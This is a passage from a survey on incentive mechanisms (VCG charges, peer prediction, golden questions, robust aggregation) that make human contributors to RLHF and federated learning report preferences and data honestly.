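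Group 1 could get B by claiming that A is worth nothing to it. It would gain 0.4, but group 2's value would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, so group 1 would pay 0.5 and end up 0.1 worse off. Group 2 could avoid its charge of 0.4 by letting B win, but it would then have 0.3 instead of the 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 it gets by being honest.

After the charge, a contributor's net benefit is always

own value of the chosen model + others' reported value of it − the most the others could have had alone.

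The contributor's report can't change the last term. The other two add up to the total that the developer maximises when the contributor is honest, so lying can't make the contributor better off, whatever the others report.

Contributors who work together can still cheat. Suppose group 1 registers as two groups, each claiming that B is worth 0.9 to it and A is worth 0.3. B then wins by 2.1 to 1.4. If either of the two left, B would still win by 1.2 to 1.1, so neither pays a charge.

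### Charges for a fine-tuned model

Groups that share a fine-tuned model can usually gain by lying if they pay nothing, and Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG charge to remove this gain. Each group i reports its size wᵢ and a reward model. Let vᵢ(θ) be the average reward that group i's reward model gives to the answers of model θ, and let D(θ) be the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The provider trains the model θ* that maximises

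Σ wᵢvᵢ(θ) − D(θ)

and charges group i

pᵢ = max over θ of [Σ_{j≠i} wⱼvⱼ(θ) − D(θ)] − [Σ_{j≠i} wⱼvⱼ(θ*) − D(θ*)].

The first bracket is the best result the provider could have achieved for the other groups alone, and the second is the result they get. Economists call such a rule an affine maximiser, because it maximises a weighted sum of reported values plus a term that no report affects. A group's net benefit is again the provider's whole objective minus an amount the group can't influence, so reporting honestly is its best strategy, for sizes as well as rewards.

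In the earlier hospital example, Surgery prefers brief answers and Radiology prefers detailed ones, and Surgery could gain by understating how much it valued the others. With the charge, the same lies leave it worse off:

| Surgery's report | Expected reward | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 for detailed answers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 0 for detailed and balanced answers | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

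If Surgery reports honestly, it pays 0.10, which is the amount Radiology's expected reward minus the penalty falls when Surgery takes part. Without Surgery, the reward would be 0.79 and the penalty 0.09, for a net of 0.70. With Surgery, the reward is 0.60 and the penalty is zero. Surgery still does better after paying than it would by staying out and using the model tuned for Radiology, which would give it 0.41.

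The provider has little freedom to choose a different charge. Suppose a group changes its report slightly and gets a slightly better model. If the charge rises by less than the group's gain, the group benefits from exaggerating, and if it rises by more, the group benefits from understating. The charge therefore has to rise by exactly as much as the gain. Sun and colleagues prove that, under the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, any two payment rules that make honesty the best strategy differ only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect, such as a fixed rebate.

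Group sizes are whole numbers, so the proof can't vary them gradually. It connects the charges for different sizes by using a group that values all outputs equally, because such a group has no effect on the model whatever its size.

The provider may also want charges that are never negative. A truthful rule that meets this condition cannot charge less than pᵢ. If honest groups must also never have a negative net benefit, then in some cases a truthful rule can charge at most slightly more than pᵢ.

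### When the rewards are measured with error

The provider may have to use a noisy version of each reward model. Sun and colleagues show that if the noisy version differs from the reported one by at most ε on every output, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by lying, or 2ε per member. The factor of 2 arises because the error can make the best model look worse by wε and another look better by wε. Errors in the other groups' reward models create no incentive to lie, because the provider uses the same noisy values to choose the model and to set the charge.

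For Surgery, which has a size of 1, an error of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.10, twice what its first lie gained without charges. The limit is a worst case, but with errors of this size it does little to rule out gains from small lies.

When contributors supply comparisons, the provider has to infer numerical values from them, so errors are likely. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies this problem in resource allocation.

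### Tests on Llama-2 7B

Besides the simulation with groups that wanted harmless or humorous answers, Sun and colleagues tested the charges on summaries of Reddit posts, where one group cared about quality and the other about faithfulness to the original. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

The two lies tested were overstating a group's size and exaggerating the difference between the groups. Only the second requires knowledge of the other group, because the liar might report, for example, twice its own rewards minus the other group's.

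Retraining the model for every possible report would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers instead trained models on one reward model each and blended their parameters in various proportions. The rule then chose the best of these blends. Either lie raised the charge by more than the liar gained, so honesty gave the highest net benefit in every case.

The theorem already guarantees this result when the rule finds the exact best model in a fixed set. The tests are more useful as evidence that simple lies can change which real model the rule picks. They used a reward model in place of each group of people.

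The set of candidates also has to be independent of the reports. If a provider built it by training on the groups' reported rewards, a group might gain by lying to change which blends were available.

### What the charges cost

To calculate group i's charge, the provider needs the model it would have trained without group i. Ten groups therefore require eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

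- The provider can choose the best alternative from the intermediate versions saved during the main run. This needs no extra training, but those versions depend on the group's report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best.
- The provider can stop the extra runs early. This doesn't affect honesty, because the group still can't influence those runs. But the main model may then serve the other groups better than the half-trained alternative does, in which case the charge is negative and the provider has to pay the group.

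Stopping the main run early is riskier, because VCG charges may no longer make honesty the best strategy if the provider only approximates the best outcome (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*). A lie might then push training towards a better result. But if honest reports bring the objective within δ of its maximum, no group can gain more than δ by lying, because its net benefit is the objective minus a fixed amount.

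The objective also has to be additive, with each group's value as a separate term. That excludes MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler, and rules that maximise the product of everyone's rewards. Some other payment might still make honest reporting each group's best strategy under such a rule. The test is cyclic monotonicity, which requires that if several possible versions of a group each swapped their outcome for the next one's, their total value would never rise. Sun and colleagues call this condition complex to check.

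Charges work only if the provider knows how much money a point of reward is worth. Sun and colleagues put all groups' rewards on a common scale. Suppose the provider charges 1,000 euros for a point on its scale, but that point is worth 10,000 euros to group 1. In the first example, group 1 would gain 4,000 euros by getting model B and would pay only 500 euros.

Departments and advertisers can treat a charge as an ordinary business expense, but charging people for their opinions about how a model should behave is harder to justify. If people state their preferences in money, the rich have more influence, and the low-income student who needs to know about Pell Grants could be outbid. Group 2 pays 400 euros for an honest report, so the charge isn't a fine for lying.

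### Labelers and advertisers

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charges for individual labelers, who report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. In its example, one labeler gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the first answer 1/3. If that labeler reports 13/15 instead of 0.6, the first answer gets 0.6.

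The proposed remedy chooses the pooled probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and charges each labeler for moving the result away from the others' opinions. This takes only a simple calculation for each question and no extra training. But it assumes that labelers care about the pooled probabilities on the questions they answer, when they probably care about the final model's behaviour.

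The paper suggests that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or AI companies could impose them as negative payments. A company could also pay every labeler a flat fee and deduct the charge, since a fixed payment doesn't change the incentive to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several papers extend VCG-style payments to RLHF.

Advertisers already pay for influence. Soumalias and colleagues designed MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to affect a chatbot's reply to a single query. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a seller of music lessons and a seller of instruments may both want a mention. The auction has four steps:

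1. A language model writes several candidate replies, with short descriptions of the advertisers in its prompt.
2. Each advertiser reports how much it values each reply.
3. The auction draws one reply at random. The odds favour replies that the advertisers value and that the ordinary chatbot would be likely to give.
4. The auction charges each advertiser according to how its report changed the odds.

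Honesty is the best strategy on average over the random draw, even with only a few candidates, because the auction calculates the best odds for that set exactly. *MIRT* (2026) uses the same idea to place ads in social media feeds. Finding the best feed is intractable, so it applies VCG charges to a choice from a restricted set. In MOSAIC, the advertisers supply the descriptions that shape the candidates, and the theorem doesn't cover lies in those descriptions. Soumalias and colleagues say the descriptions should be factual and easy to verify.

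The researchers tested MOSAIC with Llama-2 7B on 50 queries, with two advertisers per query and 25 random repetitions. With 20 candidates, the chosen replies came close to their estimate for an ideally tuned model. At convergence, MOSAIC used about as much computation as five ordinary queries. But an advertiser can't escape an unfavourable reply by staying out of the auction, and even honest participants sometimes have a negative net benefit.

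### Rivals who train a model together

Companies may also want to make each other's models worse. In federated learning, contributors keep their data and send a central server only their proposed changes to a shared model. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that want an accurate model for themselves and inaccurate ones for their competitors.

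In the simplest version, N firms estimate an average. Each sends the server an estimate from its own data, and the server publishes the mean. A firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own, where λ measures how much the firm cares about its own accuracy. Firms can distort the estimates they send and protect themselves by giving more weight to their own data.

Suppose four firms each have an estimate with an expected squared error of 1. If all of them report honestly, the mean of their reports has an error of 0.25. If one firm adds random noise with a variance of 16 to its report, the mean's error rises to 1.25, and each rival would do better to use its own estimate alone. A rival can do better still by combining the mean with its own estimate, but this reduces its error to 0.68 at best. The firm that added the noise knows how much it added and can subtract it,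 so its own error stays at 0.25.

More noise always hurts rivals who give the mean any weight, so the game has no equilibrium with finite distortion. If the variance of the noise can't exceed 16, all four firms add the maximum in equilibrium, each has an error of 0.85, and they gain little from working together.

Dorner and colleagues add a penalty of C times the squared distance between a firm's report and the mean of all reports. The server divides each firm's penalty equally among the other firms and keeps nothing, whereas under VCG the provider keeps the charges. Honesty is an equilibrium if

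C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1),

which is 1/8 for four firms. With C at 0.2, the noise in the example still raises the firm's reward by 1, but its expected net penalty is 1.6. With only two firms, no penalty works. Both are always equally far from their mean, so the payments cancel.

This guarantee is weaker than the one under VCG. Honesty is a firm's best strategy if the other firms are honest. Dishonest equilibria also exist, although Dorner and colleagues think firms would struggle to coordinate on them. A large enough coalition could also shift the mean towards its own false reports and so reduce its members' penalties.

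Honest firms pay nothing on average if their data come from the same distribution. A firm with unusual data pays more and may refuse to join if it expects this, even though its data could be especially valuable to the model. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend low penalties and would use the scheme only for firms, not individuals.

The server can also punish suspicious reports without money, by sending the firms that made them a noisier version of the result. This works only if every firm gives the shared estimate at least some weight. A firm that relies entirely on its own data is unaffected by noise in the server's answer, so it can spoil the result for everyone else without hurting itself. Dorner and colleagues later corrected their theorem about this method, after an attempt to formalise it with a language model in the proof checker Lean showed that this condition was missing.

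For models that train over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues charge firms a penalty in every round. They prove that a large enough penalty makes a firm's most profitable amount of noise arbitrarily small. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that firms only add random noise, whose size they fix in advance.

Their experiments relaxed some of these assumptions. They trained neural networks on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers and on tweet sentiment, treating each writer or Twitter user as a client. A third of the clients added noise, and the simulated reward was based only on damage to the shared model. Adding noise increased clients' reward when there were no penalties, but with large enough penalties they did best by adding almost none. Replacing the mean with a median didn't remove the incentive to add noise, because clients could do the same damage by adding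 more.

Honest clients paid little in penalties on the handwriting task. Even with a strong penalty, 90 percent of them paid less than 0.006, while heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. On the tweets, the same share paid up to 0.034 at the strongest penalty, a substantial amount compared with the 0.079 of damage that noise could do.

### Contributors who want only their own accuracy

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that clients can gain by exaggerating their updates whenever their data differ, even if they aren't rivals. In one example, four clients want a parameter x to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the client at 2 has a loss three times as steep as the others'. Honest training ends at x = 1.25. If the client at 0 triples every update it sends, training ends at about 0.94.

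Chakarov and colleagues charge each client in proportion to the squared size of its update minus the average squared size of the others' updates. The payments add up to zero, and if the others are honest, a client can gain only a small amount by exaggerating.

However, this charge can fall hardest on the client whom the model serves worst. At x = 1.25 in the example, the honest updates have squared sizes of 6.25, 0.25, 20.25 and 2.25. The client at 2 therefore pays the most, although it told the truth, and the other three receive money. Chakarov and colleagues prove that each client's total payment shrinks as the number of clients grows, if the differences between clients don't grow too quickly.

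In the experiments, three clients trained a model together and one of them scaled up its updates. The charges removed the incentive to do so on the handwriting task and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. On the tweets, scaling up brought hardly any benefit even without the charges.

A small gain from lying in each round can add up over a long training run. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, design payments that keep the total gain below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Their scheme has no central server, so participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. In every round, the participant in each pair of neighbours whose model changed course more abruptly pays the other. Both can calculate the payment from the models they have already exchanged, so neither can misstate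 it. As training settles, honest participants' expected payments shrink to zero. The guarantee is only approximate, and reducing the limit on the gain from lying requires higher payments, which could discourage some participants from joining.

Contributors can also lie to avoid supplying data. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) consider participants who each need a certain accuracy on their own data and would rather let others pay for the labeling. A planner uses participants' reports of what their data look like to decide how many examples each must supply, then pays them exactly what those examples cost to collect. Because the payment covers their costs, participants care only about reaching the accuracy they need, and an honest report ensures that they do.

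## Can contributors be rewarded for accuracy instead?

A developer can sometimes check a report against the facts. If a driver says a road is congested, sensors in the road will later show whether that was true. The developer can then reward contributors for being right, instead of charging them for the effect their reports have on others.

Hao and Duan designed a rule of this kind for platforms such as the navigation app Waze. In each round, the platform shows contributors several prompts with two possible answers, such as one stating that a route is congested and one stating that it is clear. Each contributor reports a probability p that the first answer is right. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and tunes its language model on the result. When it later learns the outcome o, which is 1 or 0, it multiplies each contributor's weight by

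1 − α · (the average of (p − o)² over the round's prompts),

where α is a small step size. All weights start at 1 and can only fall. Accurate contributors' weights fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a road is congested. If Rosa reports p, the expected squared error is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

Rosa's report affects only the first term, which is zero when she reports honestly. Reporting 1 would raise the expected error from 0.21 to 0.30. If outcomes are independent, her report doesn't affect how later rounds multiply the weight, so honesty also maximises the expected total weight over all rounds.

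Many other ways of rewarding accuracy fail because they give contributors a reason to misreport. In an example from the same paper, a report within 0.2 of the outcome receives a weight of 1, any other report within 0.5 receives a weight of 0.5, and the rest receive 0. A contributor who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

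### Learning who is accurate

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single contributor, chosen in hindsight. With N contributors and T rounds, their rule's regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five contributors, this bound is about 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 per round over 50,000.

Under the median, regret can grow in proportion to T because the median does not depend on contributors' past accuracy. If one contributor is always right and two others always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5 and the regret is T/4.

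Expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate contributors' reliability, also has regret of order T. It infers the right answers from the reports and gives more weight to contributors whose reports are close to those answers. The inferred answers tend to follow the majority, so contributors can gain weight by reporting what they expect the majority to report. Neither this method nor the median uses the outcomes that the platform later checks, so part of the new rule's advantage comes from this extra information.

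In a simulation with five contributors, the most accurate one had over 90 percent of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge from radio measurements whether a channel was busy. Their rule had the highest win rate of the methods they compared, but the win rate was the share of test prompts that the tuned model got right and the original got wrong, which leaves out prompts that the model got wrong only after tuning. The task also had a definite answer, unlike most questions about which of two chatbot replies is better.

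The rule tolerates some errors in the checks. If the sensors are wrong 5 percent of the time, a contributor who believes the probability is 0.9 does best to report 0.86. In general, the best report differs from the contributor's belief by at most the sensors' error rate.

### Contributors who care about their share

Hao and Duan assume that contributors want to maximise their own weight, but a contributor's influence depends on their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that the same kind of update can reward lying when contributors care about their share.

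Suppose three contributors have equal weights, the step size is 0.5, two of them report 0, and the third believes the probability is 0.5. If the outcome is 1, the other two each lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the third keeps adds more to their share. Being accurate therefore matters more to the third contributor when the others are wrong, and they maximize their expected share by reporting about 0.53, though the gain over reporting 0.5 is tiny in this example.

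Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport by subtracting the weighted average error of all contributors from each person's error before updating the weights. The weights then add up to 1, and each contributor's share falls linearly with their own squared error, so honesty is best whatever the others report. The regret over T rounds with N contributors is at most 2√(T ln N). The proof that honesty is best covers only contributors who think one round ahead. For those who plan further ahead, they offer another truthful method, but the evidence that its average regret shrinks over time comes only from simulations.

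### Scoring labelers against each other

Nobody can check later which of two poems a labeler really preferred. Peer prediction deals with this by scoring each person's report against other people's reports.

Paying labelers simply for agreeing with each other can encourage them to hide what they think. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, give the example of an evaluator who thinks a submission is weak but expects most others to call nearly everything acceptable. The evaluator can expect to earn more by calling it acceptable too.

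*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) avoids this by combining a bonus with a penalty. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, in an unknown order, and labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Nora compares A with B, Owen compares C with B, and Petra compares C with A.

If Nora picks A, Nora receives one euro if Owen picks C and pays one euro if Petra picks C. If Nora picks B, Nora receives one euro if Owen picks B and pays one euro if Petra picks A. When Nora actually prefers A and the others are honest, the odds are:

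| Nora's report | Chance of the bonus | Chance of the penalty | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 58% | 42% | +16 cents |
| B (false) | 42% | 58% | −16 cents |

Nora's preference is evidence that A is good and B is bad, so it is also evidence that Owen will reject B and that Petra will choose A over C.

Labelers gain nothing by agreeing to pick whichever answer comes first in each pair, because the bonus and the penalty then cancel. But if everyone reports the opposite of their true choices, they earn as much as they would by being honest. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that, except for this reversal, honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all labelers use the same strategy.

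The bonus-penalty formula in *Carrot and Stick* also works without the analyst knowing in advance how likely each answer is. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives the need for this knowledge as one reason organisations rarely used peer prediction. It also cites laboratory evidence that people don't always tell the truth under peer prediction.

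Labelers may also dislike risky pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) notes that the usual guarantees assume people care only about their average score. It proposes a stronger condition, under which an honest labeler is at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn more than any given amount. The payment rule in the 2026 paper on ordinal agreement meets this condition for rankings. It pays labelers according to how many pairs they and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. This works only if, given everything a labeler knows, each of their honest comparisons is more likely than not to match the peer's.

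Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model labelers who choose how much effort to put in and whether to answer honestly. They set three conditions for a good payment method, which are roughly that labelers shouldn't be able to settle into answering without looking at what they're labeling, that honesty should be close to the best strategy when others are honest, and that effort should be rewarded. They propose a method called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hoped to prove that it could meet all three.

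### Hidden test questions

Developers can also mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work and pay a bonus to annotators who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like all the others. They select the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90 percent of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

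Adding test questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because annotators who know that a longer test is more reliable can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the test result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4. If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of judging a diligent one wrongly would fall exponentially with n.

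They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Some hidden questions were realistic, while others contained an instruction, such as "choose the first option". Annotators who got all the hidden questions right were also more accurate on the rest of the task, and the gap was larger with the realistic questions. This is good evidence that hidden questions identify careful annotators, but weaker evidence that a bonus makes annotators more careful.

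### Comparing a whole dataset with everyone else's

A contributor who supplies a whole dataset may pad it with invented records to earn more. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, discourage this by testing how well each contributor's data predict everyone else's. Suppose several hospitals share blood pressure readings:

1. The analyst draws one reading at random from the other hospitals' data, such as 140.
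2. The analyst finds the share of the others' remaining readings that are no higher, say 70 percent.
3. Using only the first hospital's data and general assumptions about how such data vary, the analyst calculates the best estimate of that share, say 65 percent.
4. The hospital's penalty is the squared difference, 0.05² = 0.0025.

If all the data come from the same distribution and the other hospitals are honest, a hospital minimises its expected penalty by reporting honestly. The analyst already makes the best possible estimate from the hospital's true data, so changing the data can't improve the estimate, although adding more genuine readings does. With 100 readings from this hospital and many more from the others, the expected penalty is at most about 0.0025.

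The assumptions in step 3 can be hard to specify for text or images, so Clinton and colleagues also give a second version that doesn't need them. In that version, honesty is only approximately an equilibrium. In their experiments, contributors who padded their datasets, sometimes with output from image generators or language models, received larger penalties than honest contributors.

### Contributors who would rather change the model

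These guarantees assume that contributors care about their pay, weight or penalty and not about what the developer does with their reports. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) noted that research on peer prediction makes this assumption. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, knew of no peer-prediction model that could handle contributors with an outside interest in the result.

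Wüthrich and colleagues show that such an interest can give experts a reason to misreport even when the truth eventually becomes known. In their example, a city asks experts for the probability of an extreme storm and spends more on flood barriers if the answer is higher. Suppose an expert with ties to a construction company believes the probability is 0.3. The city pays the expert 100 · (1 − (p − o)²) euros, where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the storm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The expert also gains 20 cents from the extra construction for every percentage point added to the report. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3 lowers the expert's expected payment from the city by one euro but adds two euros from construction.

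If the city pays ten times as much for accuracy, the best exaggeration shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1. It never reaches zero, because a very small lie barely reduces accuracy but still moves the decision. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment rule with a finite budget can rule out manipulation if the decision responds to the reports. The distortion that remains possible is at least proportional to the experts' total outside interest divided by the budget. A large enough budget can, however, make bribes cost the briber more than the result is worth.

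Labelers can't exaggerate slightly when they choose between two answers, so a bonus for accuracy can outweigh a small interest in how the model turns out. Nora would give up 32 cents by lying, and one label in a large dataset usually changes the model very little. But when two answers seem almost equally good, a labeler's preference reveals little about what others will choose. Honesty then earns hardly more than lying, so even a weak interest in the model could lead the labeler to lie.

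Contributors can also be honest most of the time and lie only where it matters to them. Suppose a resident wants a navigation app to send drivers elsewhere, and reports a 100 percent chance of congestion on their own street when they believe it is 10 percent. Under Hao and Duan's rule, with 20 prompts in the round and the step size set for five contributors and 500 rounds, this lie would reduce the resident's weight by an expected 0.2 percent. Accurate reports about other roads would give the resident more influence over the app's predictions for their own street.

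Hidden test questions have the same weakness, because they can't cover the disputed subjects on which a strategic labeler would misreport.

### Sincere contributors with unusual views

A person with rare but genuine preferences can look inaccurate. Suppose Nora likes short answers and knows that most people don't. A is the shortest answer, and the others value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. If Nora honestly chooses A, the chance of a bonus is 27 percent and the chance of a penalty is 73 percent, for an expected loss of 46 cents. Choosing B would earn an expected 46 cents, so under the bonus-penalty formula Nora has a reason to hide a sincere preference.

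The theorem behind the formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all labelers judge the same underlying quality and don't know in advance which answers others will like. The 2026 method for rankings allows some labelers to be less reliable than others, but it also assumes a shared underlying order.

Test questions can also exclude honest people. An annotator who sincerely agrees with the expected answer 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20 questions right. A reward model may be confident about a question because people who would have disagreed contributed little to its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the selected questions, which would help if the experts' views are varied enough.

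Assuming a single distribution causes the same problem for datasets. At a children's hospital, 95 percent of readings might be 140 or lower, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. The penalty for that draw would be about 0.06, or 25 times the limit for a typical hospital with 100 readings. The children's hospital could reduce its penalty by adding invented adult patients to its data.

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, build a similar preference into payments to companies or devices that train a model together. The payments reward participants for making the mix of labels in their data more like a reference mix. This speeds up training, but it can discourage participants from contributing the unusual cases the model has been trained on least.

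Quality control without payments has similar effects. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority votes and standard measures of agreement treat disagreement as error, which silences minorities on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) finds that filters meant to catch careless or automated answers can instead remove sincere annotators with minority opinions. Most spammers' answers were distributed similarly to those of good annotators. Under most of the methods tested, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately.

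A developer could score labelers only against people with similar tastes. But if the developer learns those tastes from the labelers' own answers, a strategic labeler could join whichever group holds the views they want to promote and score well by agreeing with it.

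## Do methods built to resist attackers also stop contributors with a stake?

Rewards for accuracy don't stop contributors who care more about the model than about their pay. A developer might instead accept that some data will be false and look for a method that works anyway. Researchers who study attackers have developed many such methods. These researchers commonly assume that an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and then replace up to a fraction ε of it with anything. A method is corruption-robust if its error stays below a limit that depends on ε, whatever the attacker does. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the error from corruption, because the false share stays the same.

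### Discarding the least plausible comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed a preference-learning method with a guarantee of this kind. The attacker may change the labels, the features of the outputs, or both. Honest labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method estimates the weights in five steps:

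1. Rescale the features so that they vary by similar amounts, and filter out suspicious outliers.
2. Set all the weights to zero.
3. Calculate how probable each label is under the current weights, and keep the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons whose labels are most probable.
4. Refit the weights to those comparisons.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the fit improves by less than ε².

A separate robust procedure then finds a policy that earns a high reward under these weights. The trimming works because it discards false labels that strongly contradict the other data, so any that remain must look fairly plausible and do limited harm.

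The guarantee is strongest when the data have uniform coverage, meaning the comparisons test every combination of features. The policy's loss is then roughly proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data test the least-tested combination, and the theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε. If only 200 of 10,000 comparisons test whether labelers like humour, an attacker who controls 2 percent of the data can falsify all 200, and no method could then recover the true weight on humour. Under two weaker coverage conditions, the loss grows with √ε or with the fourth root of ε. When ε is 1 percent, these roots are 10 and 32 percent, before multiplying by other factors.

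Mandal and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid world but not on a language model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a related idea on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method tunes the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and gives less weight to labels that the model confidently contradicts. When they reversed 10 to 30 percent of the labels at random, their model's answers won 53–55 percent of the time against those of a model trained in the standard way on unaltered labels. Against the same baseline, a model trained in the standard way on the altered labels won 46 percent of the time with 10 percent reversed and 34 percent with 30 percent reversed. Part of the new method's advantage is unrelated to false labels, since it also won 53 percent of the time when no labels were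 reversed.

Random errors are easier to correct than a strategic labeler's lies, which all push the model in the same direction. In simulations, Luo and colleagues also reversed labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preferences. Standard training then produced weights about 34 degrees away from the true ones, compared with 9 degrees when all labels were correct. The new method reduced the error only to 32 degrees.

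### A robust method that labelers can manipulate

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a stronger guarantee for the case where only labels can be false. With uniform coverage, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

(1/γξ) · (ε + √(ln(1/δ)/n)),

where n is the number of comparisons and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. As in the bound for the median method, the factor 1/γ grows exponentially as preferences get stronger. Zhou and colleagues also report that the original proof by Mandal and colleagues wrongly left this factor out. The July 2026 version of that paper has an exponential factor in its bound.

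Without privacy noise on the labels, the method that Zhou and colleagues analyse is the standard maximum-likelihood fit with a limit on the weights. This fit is robust because each label can only be A or B, which limits the influence of a false one. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, about 73 percent of honest labels favour A. An attacker who switches 5 percent of all the labels from A to B lowers the estimated difference to 0.76. If the true difference is 3, the same attack lowers the estimate to 2.2, which illustrates why the bound is looser for strong preferences.

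So the standard pooled fit is corruption-robust, even though labelers can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose 600 of 900 labelers prefer a frank answer to a guarded one by 0.1, and the other 300 prefer the guarded answer by 3. If they all answer honestly and equally often, 63 percent of the labels favour the guarded answer. Each labeler can help their own side by always voting for it, and one labeler doing this changes at most about 0.05 percent of the labels. But if everyone does it, a third of the labels change and 67 percent favour the frank answer, which is much worse for the group as a whole. The robustness guarantee is almost meaningless when ε, the fraction of labels corrupted, is a third.

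A dictatorship has the opposite problem. Nobody can gain by lying, but a dictator who wants the model to fail can ruin it by reporting honestly. If 5 of 100 contributors are attackers, a random dictatorship with equal odds gives one of them complete control 5 percent of the time. When each contributor reports a single number, taking the median gives no one a reason to lie, and attackers who make up less than half of the contributors can't push the result outside the range of the honest reports.

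### The geometric median

Many models need more than one number, and the geometric median extends the median to these cases. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) treats each contributor as a voter who pulls the result towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is. The result settles where the pulls cancel out, so a minority cannot drag it arbitrarily far, even by working together.

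A single voter can still gain by lying. Suppose three people choose how much detail and caution a model should have. Tara wants (0, 0), Sami wants (0, 2), and Uma wants an enormous amount of detail, so Uma always pulls almost exactly towards more detail. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. If everyone is honest, this happens at about (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from Sami's ideal. If Sami reports (0, 3) instead, the result moves to about (0.87, 1.5), which is 1 from Sami's ideal. The lie gives Sami more caution, but also some extra detail that Sami doesn't want.

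Taking the median of each coordinate separately would remove Sami's incentive to lie, but the result would be (0, 0), which is 2 away from Sami's ideal.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no worst-case limit on a voter's relative gain from lying to the geometric median. Large gains require other people's reports to lie almost along a line and the liar's ideal point to be in a very particular place. With many voters, whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five coordinates, the relative gain does have a limit. It depends on how strongly the other voters' pulls resist a shift in each direction. If the strongest resistance is Λ times the weakest, honesty leaves a voter at most

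(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ)

times as far from their ideal point as the best lie would. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this value for two coordinates, and Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, extends it to any number. The multiple is 1 when resistance is equal in all directions, 1.25 when Λ is 4, and about 5 when Λ is 100.

These are ratios, and the distances involved may be tiny. One voter among thousands can barely move the result, so only a voter whose ideal point is already very close to the result can gain by a large factor.

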